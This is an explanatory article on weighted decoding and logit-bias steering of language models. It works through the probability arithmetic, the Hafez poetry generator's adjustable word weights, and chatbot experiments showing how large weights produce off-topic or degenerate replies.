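# Weighted decoding and word-list steering of language models: why the weight is hard to tune and how off-topic output arises

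## How re-weighting changes a language model's next word

Weighted decoding steers a language model while it writes, without retraining it. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to estimate which word comes next. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text and estimating again. Before each choice, a second component scores the candidate words for an attribute the user wants, such as a topic, a cheerful tone or asking questions, and the system adds these scores to the model's own. A number called the weight sets how much the added scores count.

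The weight is hard to tune. A small weight barely changes the text, while a large one causes repetition, strings of topic words or a fluent reply unrelated to the user's message. The weight at which these problems start varies from one input to the next. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) steered a small chatbot this way and found that the boundary for nonsensical output "differs from example to example". The arithmetic of a single decoding step explains much of this.

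### From raw scores to a word

A model's unit of output is the token, a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. They depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising only the third logit from 0 to 2 increases its probability from 3.5% to 21% and shrinks the other two in proportion.

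*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that the probability of a whole text is the product of these one-step probabilities. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so systems usually add their logarithms instead.

The system still has to pick a token. Greedy search takes the most probable one. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each of them, retains those with the highest total scores, and returns the best at the end. See and colleagues kept 20 partial texts. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which the draw is between "coffee", "water", "tea", "rice" and "chai". Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a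 threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95, so the number of candidates varies.

The method used to pick each word matters when interpreting older results. The first weighted-decoding systems used beam search, which designers of conversational and creative systems have since largely abandoned, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) was early to make this change. Its weighted-decoding experiments with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, used top-5 sampling instead because beam search degraded the model's language.

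### The weighted-decoding rule

The usual formula comes from Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, a poetry generator, and See and colleagues carried it over to dialogue:

new score(word) = log P(word | text so far) + Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(word)

Each f is a feature, a function that assigns the word a number, and each w is the weight on that feature. A feature can be yes-or-no (whether the word is on a list), a count (its length in letters) or a continuous quantity (how common it is). A positive weight makes words with high feature values more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely. A weight of minus infinity on a yes-or-no feature rules out every word that has the feature. Each feature adds its weight times its value to the word's score, so weights on different features are not comparable. A weight of 5 adds 5 to the score of a word on a list, but it adds 50 to the score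 of a ten-letter word if the feature counts letters.

Under beam search the new scores go straight into the running totals. Three listed words at a weight of 5 earn a text a bonus of 15, enough to overtake a rival text that the model rates about three million times more probable. Under sampling, the system applies the softmax to the new scores, which gives

P′(word) = P(word) · exp(Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(word)) / Z

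where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. It makes no difference whether the system adds the bonus to the logit or to the log-probability, because the two differ by a constant that is the same for every word.

A second form of the rule starts from a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute. *GeDi* (2020), a method for guiding a language model with such a classifier, multiplies the two probabilities and puts an exponent on the classifier's:

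P′(word) ∝ P(word | text so far) · P(attribute | text so far + word)^λ

When the exponent λ is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and it gives the model's distribution over next words given that the text has the attribute, provided the classifier's estimates are right. *GeDi* sets λ above 1 to steer more strongly toward the attribute. Bayes' rule then no longer justifies the formula, which *GeDi* presents as a heuristic that worked well in practice but is not necessarily optimal. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a case of the general rule, with log P(attribute | text so far + word) as the feature and λ as the weight.

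*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) defines weighted decoding to include both neural network scorers and handwritten scoring functions. The typical handwritten scorer is a bag of words, an unordered list that stands for the topic or attribute. People can compile the list themselves or derive it from text statistics. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics, scoring each token by how much more often it occurs in, say, elementary-level texts than in texts of other levels. A list takes almost no compute to apply, and anyone can read it. But it ignores context, so "bank" gets the same boost whether the text is about a river or a mortgage. See and colleagues also point out that any property of a whole utterance has to be redefined in terms of single words.

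A discriminator, which is a trained classifier, evaluates the candidate word together with the text before it, so the same word can score well in one sentence and badly in another. It needs training data and adds computation at every step. Its effect also depends on how much its estimates differ between candidate words. Suppose the classifier's estimate is 0.9 with one candidate word and 0.3 with another. At λ = 1, the first word's probability relative to the second's is multiplied by 3, and at λ = 5 by 243. If the two estimates are 0.52 and 0.50, the factor at λ = 5 is only about 1.2.

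### What a weight does to the odds

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a word list, where the feature is 1 for words on the list and 0 for all others. Let p be the share of the probability that the unsteered model gives to all the listed words together. The weight multiplies that share by e^w and leaves the remaining 1 − p alone. After rescaling, the list holds

p·e^w / (1 − p + p·e^w)

The odds that the next word is a listed one are p/(1 − p), and adding w to the listed words' scores multiplies those odds by e^w. This also holds for a list of one word. A weight of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, a weight of 2 by 7.4 and a weight of 5 by 148. *Plug and Play Language Models* describes the same operation as multiplying the probability of each listed word by 1 + τ before rescaling, so a weight of 5 corresponds to a τ of about 147.

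How much difference a given factor makes depends on where p started. Take a list of sea words (sea, ship, harbour, wave, tide) and three openings, with invented but plausible starting shares:

| Opening | Share at w = 0 | Share at w = 2 | Share at w = 5 | Weight that gives the list half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The accountant signed the …" | 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 6.9 |
| "On Saturday we drove to the …" | 5% | 28% | 89% | 2.9 |
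| "The captain steered for the …" | 30% | 76% | 98% | 0.8 |

A weight of 2 has almost no effect on the accountant sentence, but in the captain sentence it makes the model choose a sea word three times out of four. With a weight of 5, which Ghazvininejad and colleagues gave to words a user asked for, the model has the accountant sign a ship or a harbour about one time in eight, and it almost always chooses a sea word in the other two sentences.

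The last column gives the threshold, the weight at which the list's new share is one half, which is w = ln((1 − p)/p). The list's share follows an S-shaped curve around this threshold, rising from 12% of the probability two units below it to 88% two units above. The weight therefore gives gradual control only over a range of about four units. Outside that range, the list gets either very little of the probability or nearly all of it. The thresholds for the accountant and the captain are about six units apart, so no single weight falls within the gradual range for both. At 3.9, halfway between them, sea words take about 5% of the probability in the accountant's sentence and more than 95% in the captain's.

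Negative weights work the same way but make the listed words less likely. At −5, the list's share of the probability in the captain's sentence drops from 30% to 0.3%, so listed words are still possible but rare.

The effect of a weight also depends on how the next word is picked. Greedy search always takes the most probable word, so the S-curve becomes a sudden jump. If the best unlisted word has a probability of 40% and the best listed word 1%, the output switches to the listed word once the weight exceeds ln(40), or about 3.7. With top-k sampling, the result depends on whether the boost comes before or after the cut to k candidates. *Plug and Play Language Models* applies the boost first and then keeps the top five, so a strong weight can lift a low-ranked word into the five. An and colleagues cut the candidates first and boost only the best-scoring tokens among those that remain, so no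 weight can bring in a word from outside the model's own top candidates. The useful range was still narrow. On a reading-level task with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, their accuracy peaked at a bias of 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

### Logit bias in commercial interfaces

Commercial providers have offered programmers the same operation under the name "logit bias". OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, lists a parameter that assigns tokens values between −100 and 100, which are added to the logits before sampling. According to the page, values between −1 and 1 should make a token somewhat less or more likely, while −100 should ban it and 100 should cause it to be selected exclusively. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds by 2.7 and a bias of 100 multiplies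 them by a 44-digit number.

The interface works on tokens, which complicates the use of a word list. In its help page, OpenAI suppresses the word "time" by biasing two tokens, one with a leading space and one without, and warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. Biasing a fragment of a long word also affects every other word that contains the fragment. To show how to encourage a word, OpenAI gives "microwave" a bias of 5 after a prompt about reheating soup. It advises trying a smaller value if the model repeats the word too often, so the weight is tuned by trial and error.

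As of late 2026, the logit bias parameter is still current, but not all newer models support it. OpenAI's reference page had no deprecation notice for it in October 2026, though OpenAI said there that support can differ for newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also documents logit bias, but it listed the parameter as unsupported for reasoning models in July 2025 and still did in May 2026, in documentation that covered models up to GPT-5.5.

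The control remains common outside that group. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, cite documentation for it in the major software for running models and in several hosted services. They improved models' results on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks by learning one fixed bias for each token in the vocabulary. However, their derivation shows that the ideal correction depends on the prompt and the text written so far, and a fixed bias cannot adjust to either.

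### Off-topic and degenerate output

Boosting the listed words too strongly produces two kinds of bad text, off-topic and degenerate. Suppose a system is boosting sea words when a user writes that a cancelled train made them miss their sister's wedding. An off-topic reply would be "The harbour is lovely at this time of year, and the ships leave at dawn", which is good English about the sea but does not answer the user. A degenerate reply would be "Sea ship sea harbour the tide tide sea wave sea", which is not grammatical English.

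Off-topic output can begin with one token. If a reply starts "I'm so sorry, was the" and the boost makes "ship" the next word, the model then continues a text about a ship, and may do so fluently. The mention of a ship also raises the starting share of the other sea words, so the same weight has more effect at later steps. Output becomes degenerate when listed words are chosen even where the grammar requires a word such as "of" or "was". If the list's starting share stayed at 5% throughout a twenty-token reply, a weight of 2 would produce between five and six listed words on average, and a weight of 5 about eighteen.

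Researchers often track such damage with two automatic measures, perplexity and distinct-n. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a language model assigns to each token in a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. Distinct-n, or Dist-n, is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. For example, "Sea ship sea ship sea ship" has two different words out of six, so its Dist-1 is 0.33, and two different pairs out of five, so its Dist-2 is 0.4.

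Perplexity can be a misleading sign of damage, because repeated words are easy to predict and can lower it. Steering can also move it in either direction. With Llama 3.1 8B, An and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.88 for their method against 11.99 for plain prompting on the reading-level task, but 25.92 against 18.58 on a politeness task. Perplexity and Dist-n, computed on the reply alone, would not flag the sentence about the harbour, which is fluent and hardly repeats a word. To detect off-topic output, a human reader or a separate measure of relevance has to compare the reply with what the user wrote.

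## Hafez: a poetry generator with adjustable word weights

Ghazvininejad and colleagues wrote the weighted-decoding formula in 2017 for Hafez, a program that generates rhyming verse on any topic a user types in. Its language model is a recurrent neural network, then the standard design, which processes a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Users could change the weights with sliders and rate the resulting poems, and the researchers used the ratings to choose better default weights. They needed the ratings because, as Ghazvininejad (2017) explains in *Neural Creative Language Generation*, creative writing has no quantitative measure of quality, so the parameters of a program that produces it are hard to tune.

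### From a topic to a stanza

The main steps date from an earlier version, which Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues described in *Generating Topical Poetry* (2016). The program first lists 1,000 words and phrases related to the topic. It finds them with word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For "colonel", the list includes "lieutenant colonel" with a similarity of 0.77 and "army" with 0.55. The program then randomly draws pairs of rhyming words from this list to end the lines, favouring words close to the topic and accepting near rhymes such as "Viking" and "fighting".

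Hafez then builds a finite-state acceptor, a map of every word sequence that obeys the rules of the verse form. Each point on the map records the line number and the number of syllables so far in that line. Each arrow leaving a point carries a word whose stresses fit what comes next in iambic pentameter, a line of ten syllables that alternate between unstressed and stressed. For example, after the first syllable of a line, the word "table" leads to the point for three syllables. At the end of each line, the only arrow carries the chosen rhyme word. Hafez also excludes words whose stress depends on context, including "to", "it", "in" and "is".

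Every path through the acceptor is formally a correct sonnet, but most are meaningless. The acceptor for the topic "natural language" had 10²²⁹ paths, and one picked at random begins "Of pocket solace ammunition grammar." The recurrent network, trained on 94,882 English song lyrics, looks for a fluent path using a beam search that keeps 50 partial poems and extends them only with words the acceptor allows. The search works backwards from the last rhyme word, because if it ran forwards, probably none of the 50 partial lines would lead naturally into the fixed rhyme word.

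The 2016 version already adjusted the network's scores in two ways. Lyrics are repetitive, and the network tended to produce runs like "never ever ever ever ever", so the authors penalised words that had already appeared. The network also filled lines with safe words such as pronouns and articles, so they added a bonus for words related to the topic. To test the bonus, they generated sonnets on 40 topics with and without it, keeping the rhyme words the same. The 23 judges preferred the sonnet with the bonus in 54% of comparisons and the one without it in 18%, and could not decide in the rest. This is the best-controlled evidence that a weight improved Hafez's poems, but the test compared only one bonus with no bonus, so it does not show how large the bonus should be.

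### Eight features and seven sliders

The 2017 version turned these adjustments into user settings and added others. It scores each word that the acceptor allows on eight features:

| Feature | Value for a candidate word |
|---|---|
| Encouraged or banned words | 1 if the user listed the word, otherwise 0 |
| Curse words | 1 if the word is on a prepared list, otherwise 0 |
| Repetition | 1 if the word is already in the poem, otherwise 0 |
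| Alliteration | 1 if the word starts with the same consonant sound as the one generated before it, otherwise 0 |
| Word length | The number of letters, squared |
| Topical words | 1 if the word is on the list related to the topic, otherwise 0 |
| Sentiment | A score from a published word list, from negative to positive |
| Concreteness | A score from published ratings of how concrete each word is |

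The weight on the user's own words is fixed at +5 for encouraged words and −5 for banned ones. The other seven weights are adjustable. Because −5 is a finite penalty, a banned word can still appear if the alternatives that fit the metre are unlikely enough.

Hafez squares the word length, so a ten-letter word has a value of 100 and a four-letter word has a value of 16. Even a weight of 0.1 adds 8.4 more to the longer word's score than to the shorter word's, which multiplies the longer word's odds against the shorter one by about 4,400. The same weight on the topical feature multiplies a listed word's odds by only 1.1.

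In the paper's example, a user asks for a poem about love and then moves the sliders towards positive sentiment and a little alliteration. The line "A lonely part of you and me tonight" becomes "A lovely dream of you and me tonight", and phrases such as "The lucky lady" appear. The rhyme words stay the same. The program wrote four lines in about two seconds, down from 20 seconds in the earlier version, which made it practical to collect many ratings.

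### Setting the defaults from star ratings

The researchers chose the first default weights by intuition. To improve them, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker picked a topic, generated a poem with the default weights and rated it from one to five stars. The worker then moved the sliders to produce at least five more poems with the same rhyme words and rated those too. Workers did not have to improve on the default poem, but they earned a bonus if expert judges called their best poem "great". The researchers collected 62 completed tasks.

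For each adjusted poem they calculated how far the worker had moved each weight from its default (Δw) and how many stars the poem had gained or lost against the default poem (Δr). Working with differences was meant to cancel out the effect of the topic and the rhyme words, since some topics make better poems at any setting. They then fitted a quadratic curve to the data for each weight separately:

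Δr = a(Δw)² + bΔw + c

When a is negative, the curve peaks at Δw = −b/(2a). Each weight was reset to the value at its curve's peak. The new defaults favoured topical and positive words and discouraged concrete words and repetition.

The default poem was the worker's favourite in 10% of the tasks. In 71%, the worker gave at least one adjusted poem more stars than the default, and the best poems gained 1.4 stars on average. Workers might have overrated poems they had helped to make, so 18 other people compared the default poems with the reported favourites, and they agreed with the original ranking in 72% of cases. In a separate test, 29 users compared poems made with the old and new default weights on the same topics and rhymes, and preferred the poems made with the new weights in 59% of cases.

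### How much the ratings show

These figures are weaker evidence for the sliders than they look. Each worker chose among at least six poems, so if the weights had no effect on quality, the default would be the favourite in at most about 10 of the 62 tasks, compared with the 6 or so observed. The gain of 1.4 stars could also come from picking the best of several poems. If ratings of equally good settings varied with a standard deviation of about 1.1 stars, the best of six poems would beat the default by roughly 1.4 stars on average. The check with 18 outsiders addresses workers' pride in their own poems but not this problem, because outsiders would also tend to prefer a poem that turned out well by luck.

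Beam search is deterministic, so a worker who wanted another poem with the same rhymes had to change a weight. The sliders therefore gave workers more attempts as well as control over style. A comparison with randomly moved sliders would have separated the two effects.

The result for the new defaults is also uncertain. If each of the 29 users made one comparison, 59% means 17 of them, and a fair coin lands heads at least 17 times in 29 tosses about 23% of the time. Ghazvininejad and colleagues reported no significance test. They concluded that even with the new defaults, users could usually get a better poem by adjusting the weights to suit its topic and rhyme words.

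Whatever the ratings can prove, there is good reason to expect the effect of a topical weight to depend on the topic. Of the 1,000 words that the 2016 version found for the topic "Viking", only 32 were in its vocabulary of 14,368 words. The weight can raise the probability only of words in the vocabulary, so for "Viking" it acts on a short list that starts with a small share of the probability. The list is probably much longer for a common song subject such as love. A weight that barely changes the Viking poem may therefore put too many topical words in the love poem.

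Fitting the weights one at a time causes a different problem, because their effects interact. A strong topical weight makes the same few topical words likely at every step, so it needs a stronger penalty on repetition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rating changes by 2x − x² − y² − xy, where x is the change in the topical weight and y the change in the repetition weight. Tuning each weight with the other at its default gives x = 1 and y = 0. The best combination is x = 1.33 and y = −0.67, which raises the rating by a third more. Such a combination cannot be found from seven separate curves, and 62 tasks are few for estimating the 21 pairwise interactions among seven weights.

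A curve with a single peak can be the wrong shape for users' preferences, as it is for sentiment. Users preferred both more positive and more negative words to the neutral default, with a slight lean towards positive. Ghazvininejad likewise said in a USC Viterbi news article, *A Rose is a Rose is an Algorithm* (2017), that people liked positive or negative poems but not neutral ones. A quadratic fitted to such ratings is lowest near the default and highest at one end of the range that users tried. Resetting the weight to that highest point shifts every poem towards cheerfulness, including those for users who wanted a sad one.

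### What the verse form hides

Hafez prevents some of the problems that large weights cause in other systems. Each one-syllable word in its vocabulary counts as either stressed or unstressed, and the syllables of a line must alternate, so no such word can directly follow itself, as in "ship ship ship", at any weight. The poem also cannot drift far from its topic, because the program usually takes the last word of each line from the topic list before the network writes anything. In *Neural sequence models*, a thesis by a Hafez co-author, Shi (2018) explains that the acceptor keeps track of metre and rhyme, while the network is responsible for grammar and sense. The system guarantees metre and rhyme but not grammar or sense.

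A request for a poem is also easier to satisfy than a chat message. A user gives Hafez a topic, and a stanza full of topical words is on topic almost by definition. A chatbot has to answer a message, and the formula has no term that measures whether it does. This became important when See and colleagues applied the formula to dialogue. One of Hafez's stanzas on the Civil War contains the line "An endless nation on eternal war". A reader can take this as an image in a poem, but it would make little sense as an answer to a question about the war.

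Hafez still produces faulty lines. Benhardt, Hase and colleagues (2018), in *Shall I Compare Thee to a Machine-Written Sonnet?*, collected poems from Hafez's public interface and found lines such as "Life as human beings procreation!" and "An old spectacular spectacular". The second has ten syllables with the stresses in the right places, so the acceptor did not exclude it.

Readers often forgive such lines when the poem rhymes. Van de Cruys (2020), in *Automatic Poetry Generation from Prosaic Text*, asked 22 people to rate English poems from several sources on a five-point scale and to guess whether a person had written them. The sources included Hafez and a recurrent network trained on ordinary web text, with and without a rule that made its lines rhyme:

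| Source | Fluency | Coherence | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2.95 | 2.50 | 18% |
| Network with rhyme | 3.41 | 2.77 | 59% |
| Hafez | 3.44 | 3.11 | 53% |
| Human poets | 3.73 | 3.73 | 73% |

Rhyme more than tripled the share of poems that readers attributed to a person, though the generated poems were still much less coherent than those by human poets. The test used only five poems from each source. In French, however, adding rhyme lowered the share from 27% to 14%.

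A larger English test is consistent with the English results. In *Deep-speare* (2018), which describes another sonnet generator, crowd workers saw a machine-written and a human-written quatrain side by side and tried to pick the human one. They were right 67% of the time when the machine's lines did not have to rhyme and 53% of the time, close to guessing, when they did. Removing the component that controlled metre made no difference. An English literature professor who co-wrote the paper, but did not know the source of each poem, rated the rhyming quatrains above human ones for rhyme and metre but below them for readability, at 2.7 out of 5 against 4.8. Expert readers could also tell the difference in a 2018 contest that Benhardt and colleagues won with a program built on Hafez's method, where a majority of the judges correctly identified the author as human or machine in every case.

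Asking readers to guess the author is also a poor way to measure progress. According to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, readers in a 2017 experiment misattributed 53.8% of poems from a recurrent network. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), readers thought humans had written 52% of the poems from a far more capable prompted model and 54% of the poems by established poets. The two experiments used different poems and readers, but their similar results suggest that readers' guesses depend little on how good the program is. Work on controlled poetry has since moved to large language models, and some studies now rate sense separately from form. For *Shaer* (2026), an Arabic poetry generator, human judges scored fluency, coherence, meaning and poetic quality, but not metre.

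None of these reader tests varied the size of a weight. The closest evidence comes from Van de Cruys's early experiments, in which boosting topical words at every step damaged the grammar of the verse. Van de Cruys therefore applied the boost only where the network was uncertain about the next word, not where the sentence clearly required a particular one.

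## Chatbots: rare words, relatedness and questions

Researchers turned to weighted decoding in chatbots as a cure for dull replies. Conversation models of the late 2010s answered a great many messages with "I don't know" or "What are you talking about?", since a reply that fits anything is never very improbable. Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, tried to get more substance by rewarding replies that resembled the user's message. They added two terms to the beam-search score:

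score(reply) = log P(reply | message) + α · T(message, reply) + β · S(message, reply)

T measures whether the two sentences share topics. A topic model gives each word a profile over 50 topics and an estimated probability of being a content word rather than a function word such as "the". A sentence's profile is the average of its words' profiles, with function words counting for little. S compares the sentences' meanings using word vectors, also averaged over each sentence, with common words counting less. Both terms use averages over words, so the system can update them each time the search adds a word.

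The numbers α and β act as the weight. Automatic measures agree poorly with human judgement of conversation, so Baheti and colleagues tried various values on 12 messages, read the replies and kept the values that looked best. With only 12 replies to check, a setting that ruins one reply in ten would go unnoticed 28% of the time.

For the main test they took 1,000 exchanges from film scripts. The system they compared against writes 200 candidate replies and reranks them with a second model, which estimates how well each reply predicts the message it answers. "I don't know" predicts no message in particular, so it drops down the ranking. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply was plausible and whether it added new information:

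| Source of replies | Plausible | Adds information |
|---|---|---|
| Film script | 56.7% | 63.6% |
| Reranking alone, 200 candidates | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Added terms and reranking, 200 candidates | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Added terms and reranking, 10 candidates | 37.7% | 54.9% |
| Added terms alone, 10 candidates | 35.4% | 54.7% |

The added terms raised the share of informative replies by ten points, and the one-point loss in plausibility could have been due to chance. In a direct comparison, workers also found the new replies more interesting 56% of the time. But the good plausibility score depends on the large pool of candidates and the reranking. The added terms fill the pool with both sensible and nonsensical content words, and the reranking model then selects replies that fit. Some bad replies still got through. When one message described finding a runaway's car at a bus terminal, the system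 replied, "it was parked in a car crash near the road".

### Four attributes and 28 chatbots

See and colleagues controlled four attributes: repetition, specificity, relatedness to the user's last message, and question-asking. Their chatbot was a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They trained it on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, and then on PersonaChat, a collection of about 9,000 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. Each worker has a short invented profile, with lines such as "I'm left handed", and the two chat to get to know each other.

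The study compared weighted decoding with conditional training, in which the model learns to follow a control setting. To control specificity, the researchers sorted the training replies into ten levels by the average rarity of their words and gave the network each reply's level as an extra input at every word. After training, the chatbot's operator picks the level. To control how often the chatbot asks questions, they used settings from 0 to 10. They trained setting 7 on examples of which 70% contained a question mark, so at that setting about 70% of the chatbot's replies should include a question, and the model determines which ones.

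More than 100 crowdworkers then talked to each of 28 configurations of the chatbot. After six turns, the worker answered eight questions about the conversation, most on a scale from 1 to 4. The scores below are raw averages. Ratings of engagingness (how much the worker enjoyed the chat) had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so two chatbots whose averages are less than roughly 0.25 apart may differ only by chance.

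### Rare words

The uncontrolled chatbot said things like "I like all kinds of music". To make it more specific, See and colleagues rewarded rare words. If R is the number of replies in the data and c(w) the number that contain the word w, the word's inverse document frequency is

IDF(w) = log(R / c(w))

They rescaled this so that the commonest word scores 0 and the rarest 1:

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − min IDF) / (max IDF − min IDF)

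The result, normalised inverse document frequency or NIDF, served as the feature. Here are the chatbot's replies to "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment" at five weights:

| Weight | Average NIDF | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.6% | "Oh" |
| 0 | 17.1% | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| 3 | 18.3% | The same remark, followed by "How long have you been studying?" |
| 7 | 38.5% | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" |
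| 10 | 71.9% | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui bu …" |

At weight 3, the chatbot's reply shows some interest in the user. At weight 7, the reply still contains on-topic words ("majored", "philosophy", "test"), but they no longer form a sentence.

Because NIDF is a logarithm of frequency, the bonus multiplies a word's probability by a power of its rarity. Suppose the most common word occurs in 100,000 times as many replies as the rarest. For a word 1,000 times rarer than the most common one, the bonus multiplies its probability by 11 at weight 4 and by about 400 at weight 10. At weight 10, this cancels most of a rare word's usual disadvantage, and the chatbot starts using words that rarely appear in its training data, probably including scraps of other languages from Twitter.

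The human ratings show the same sequence. All six chatbots in this table have the same repetition control, and similarity is measured between the reply and the user's last message:

| Weight | NIDF | Similarity to message | Engagingness | Fluency | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 2.43 | 3.34 | 3.03 |
| −4 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 2.78 | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| 0 | 0.177 | 0.168 | 2.89 | 3.66 | 3.25 |
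| 4 | 0.212 | 0.197 | 2.99 | 3.65 | 3.37 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 0.204 | 2.96 | 3.52 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 0.404 | 0.144 | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.61 |

See and colleagues picked weight 4 as the best setting. The chatbot's word rarity at that weight also matches that of the human conversations, which was 0.212. The engagingness scores at weights 0, 4 and 6 are too close to establish where the peak lies, but the drop at 8 is far too large to be chance. Word rarity rises by about 0.04 between weights 4 and 6 and by 0.15 between 6 and 8, because a small increase in a weight near its threshold moves a large share of the probability.

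The similarity column directly measures drift off topic. Up to weight 6, rarer words make the replies slightly more relevant, presumably because a specific reply has more to do with the message than "That sounds like a lot of fun!" does. At weight 8 the similarity falls below that of the uncontrolled chatbot, but the fluency score shows that much of the output is also degenerate, so the similarity figure mixes the two kinds of failure. The workers could still tell which of two profiles the chatbot had been given 92% of the time, against 87% at weight 0. The bonus favours distinctive words, and profiles are full of them, so the chatbot kept talking about itself even as its replies became less relevant to the user's messages.

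Workers also disagreed more about the chatbot at weight 8. The standard deviation of the fluency ratings was 0.55 at weight 4, 0.76 at weight 6 and 1.25 at weight 8. The last figure is larger than it would be if workers had given each of the four marks equally often. Evidently some conversations were still fluent at weight 8 while others were not. That fits the authors' remark that the weight at which output becomes nonsense varies between examples, although differences between strict and lenient workers would also widen the spread.

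Rare words made the chatbot more interesting, although interestingness scores in the main evaluation barely moved, from 2.96 at weight 0 to 3.06 at weight 6. See and colleagues suspected that workers were rating the getting-to-know-you exercise rather than the chatbot, so they showed other workers two finished conversations side by side, one of which always came from the chatbot with only repetition control. Weight 4 won 75.5% of about 300 comparisons, and weight 6 won 84.1%. Someone tuning for interest alone would choose 6 over 4, but weight 6 makes the output somewhat less fluent and is only two units below the weight at which the output collapses.

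### Relatedness to the user's message

The chatbot often ignored what people told it. It was liable to answer "My grandfather died last month" with "Do you have any pets?" See and colleagues tried to correct this with a feature much like the similarity term of Baheti and colleagues, applied to one word at a time:

f(word) = cosine similarity between the word's vector and the vector of the user's last message

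Asked "Do you go get coffee often", the uncontrolled chatbot replied, "I do, when I am not playing the piano." At weight 5 it gave a better reply, "I do, usually at starbucks". At weight 8 it said, "Not usually, especially when you drink latte." At weight 11 it said, "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc."

The list of drinks results from scoring each word separately. If "espresso" has a similarity of 0.7 to the message and "the" has 0.1, the feature multiplies the odds of "espresso" against "the" by 20 at weight 5 and by 735 at weight 11. The fourth coffee word gets the same sort of bonus as the first, and the formula has no term that favors completing a thought. A list therefore gets the largest total bonus, since it has many related words and few function words.

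The feature had another awkward consequence. The words most similar to a message are the words of the message itself, so the chatbot tended to parrot the user. To stop this, See and colleagues had to ban it from reusing any two-word sequence from the user's messages, and from repeating one within a reply. With those bans in place, the workers gave these ratings:

| Weight | Similarity to message | Listening | Making sense | Engagingness |
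|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.84 | 3.14 | 2.48 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.37 | 3.73 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.27 | 3.49 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.03 | 3.16 | 2.39 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.10 |

As intended, similarity rises steadily in the table as the weight goes from −10 to 13. But from weight 0 upward, people felt less and less listened to. Human replies in PersonaChat have an average similarity of 0.17 to the message before them. The chatbot was already close to that at weight 0, and at weight 5 its similarity was more than twice the human level. A good answer need not share much vocabulary with the message. For example, "I'm so sorry" is a fitting response to news of a death but contains no words about dying.

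This result surprised the researchers. Before the evaluation they had annotated 100 examples themselves and found that the chatbot at weight 5 was less likely to ignore the user. The crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener than the chatbot at weight 0, though that gap of 0.10 could be chance. Its lower score for making sense is less likely to be chance. See and colleagues suggested that the more responsive chatbot takes more risks by using rarer words, and that crowdworkers are less tolerant than researchers of slight nonsense and more tolerant of bland, unrelated replies. The point about rarer words is doubtful because the text of the paper gives the word rarity at weight 5 as 0.197, but its table of automatic measures gives 0.178, the same as at weight 0.

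In a blog post about the project, See wrote that the chatbot sometimes gave good, relevant answers but mirrored the user too much and made false connections. When a user mentioned "mickey d's", slang for McDonald's, it linked this to Mickey Mouse. Word vectors are prone to this error because they record which words generally occur together, not what the user meant. At high weights the chatbot also showed less of its own character. Workers identified its profile 82% of the time at weight 0 and 62% at weight 13, where guessing would give 50%.

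### Repetition and questions

Repetition was the chatbot's worst fault and the one that weighted decoding cured most completely. With plain beam search, 47% of the word pairs in its replies had already appeared in its earlier replies, compared with 5% in the human conversations. See and colleagues put a negative weight on any word that would complete such a pair:

| Weight | Repeated pairs | Replies with a question | Engagingness |
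|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 80.9% | 2.35 |
| −0.5 | 19.7% | 73.0% | 2.56 |
| −1.25 | 4.6% | 61.2% | 2.91 |
| −3.5 | 0.8% | 48.9% | 2.95 |
| −∞ | 0.0% | 46.0% | 2.96 |

Penalizing a few words heavily is much safer than boosting a few words heavily. Even a weight of minus infinity, which bans the words outright, leaves the model nearly its whole vocabulary and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining words. A huge positive weight leaves only the listed words to choose from, so the output collapses.

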